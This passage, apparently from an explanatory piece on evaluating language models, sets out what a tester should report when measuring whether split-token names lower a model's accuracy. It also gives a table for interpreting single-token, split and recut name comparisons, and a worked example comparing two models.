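- the exact model and tokeniser, the date, and every name with its tokens as they appear in the question
- how the tester matched the names, and which faulty questions dropped out
- the temperature, the number of runs and, for an open model, the number format, software, hardware and batch size
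- the number of questions, templates and name pairs, as separate figures
- the flips in both directions for every comparison, including the one with no edit
- the average difference with a confidence interval that allows for groups, and how much the effect varied between name pairs.

Publishing the result for each question also helps, because others can then try a different analysis. The tester should choose the main comparison in advance. Four versions, several models and two levels of difficulty produce dozens of possible comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance.

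The report should state which names and questions its claim covers. According to Messing, 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes accuracy on a particular benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. A loss measured on 200 name pairs describes only those pairs, so a claim about split names in general needs the wider error bars that come from treating names as a sample.

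A loss that appears only when the original name goes still points to memorisation, whatever the tokens. The other two steps concern tokenisation. In this table, "loss" means that the interval excludes zero, and "no loss" means that it fits inside the limits set beforehand:

| From single-token to split name | From single-token to recut name | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Loss | Splitting names probably lowers this model's accuracy. |
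| Loss | No loss | Split names are harder, but reading the pieces is not the problem. The name may be rarer, or the model may have learned it badly because of the split. A comparison between tokenisers could help to decide. |
| No loss | Loss | The model copes with names that its tokeniser normally splits. Only unfamiliar cuts cause trouble, and ordinary users never produce them. |
| No loss | No loss | Splitting has no effect large enough to matter on these questions. |

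An interval that neither excludes zero nor fits inside the limits permits no conclusion except that the test was too small.

The same results help when comparing the reasoning of two models. Suppose model X scores 90% with names that both tokenisers keep whole and 84% with names that only X's tokeniser splits, while model Y scores 86% on both sets. A test using only the second set would put Y ahead by two points. The first set, where X leads by four points, is the better measure of how well each model handles the problem itself. X's six-point drop on the second set still matters to people with those names, but if the recut version shows a similar drop, the cause is probably how X processes names and not its arithmetic.
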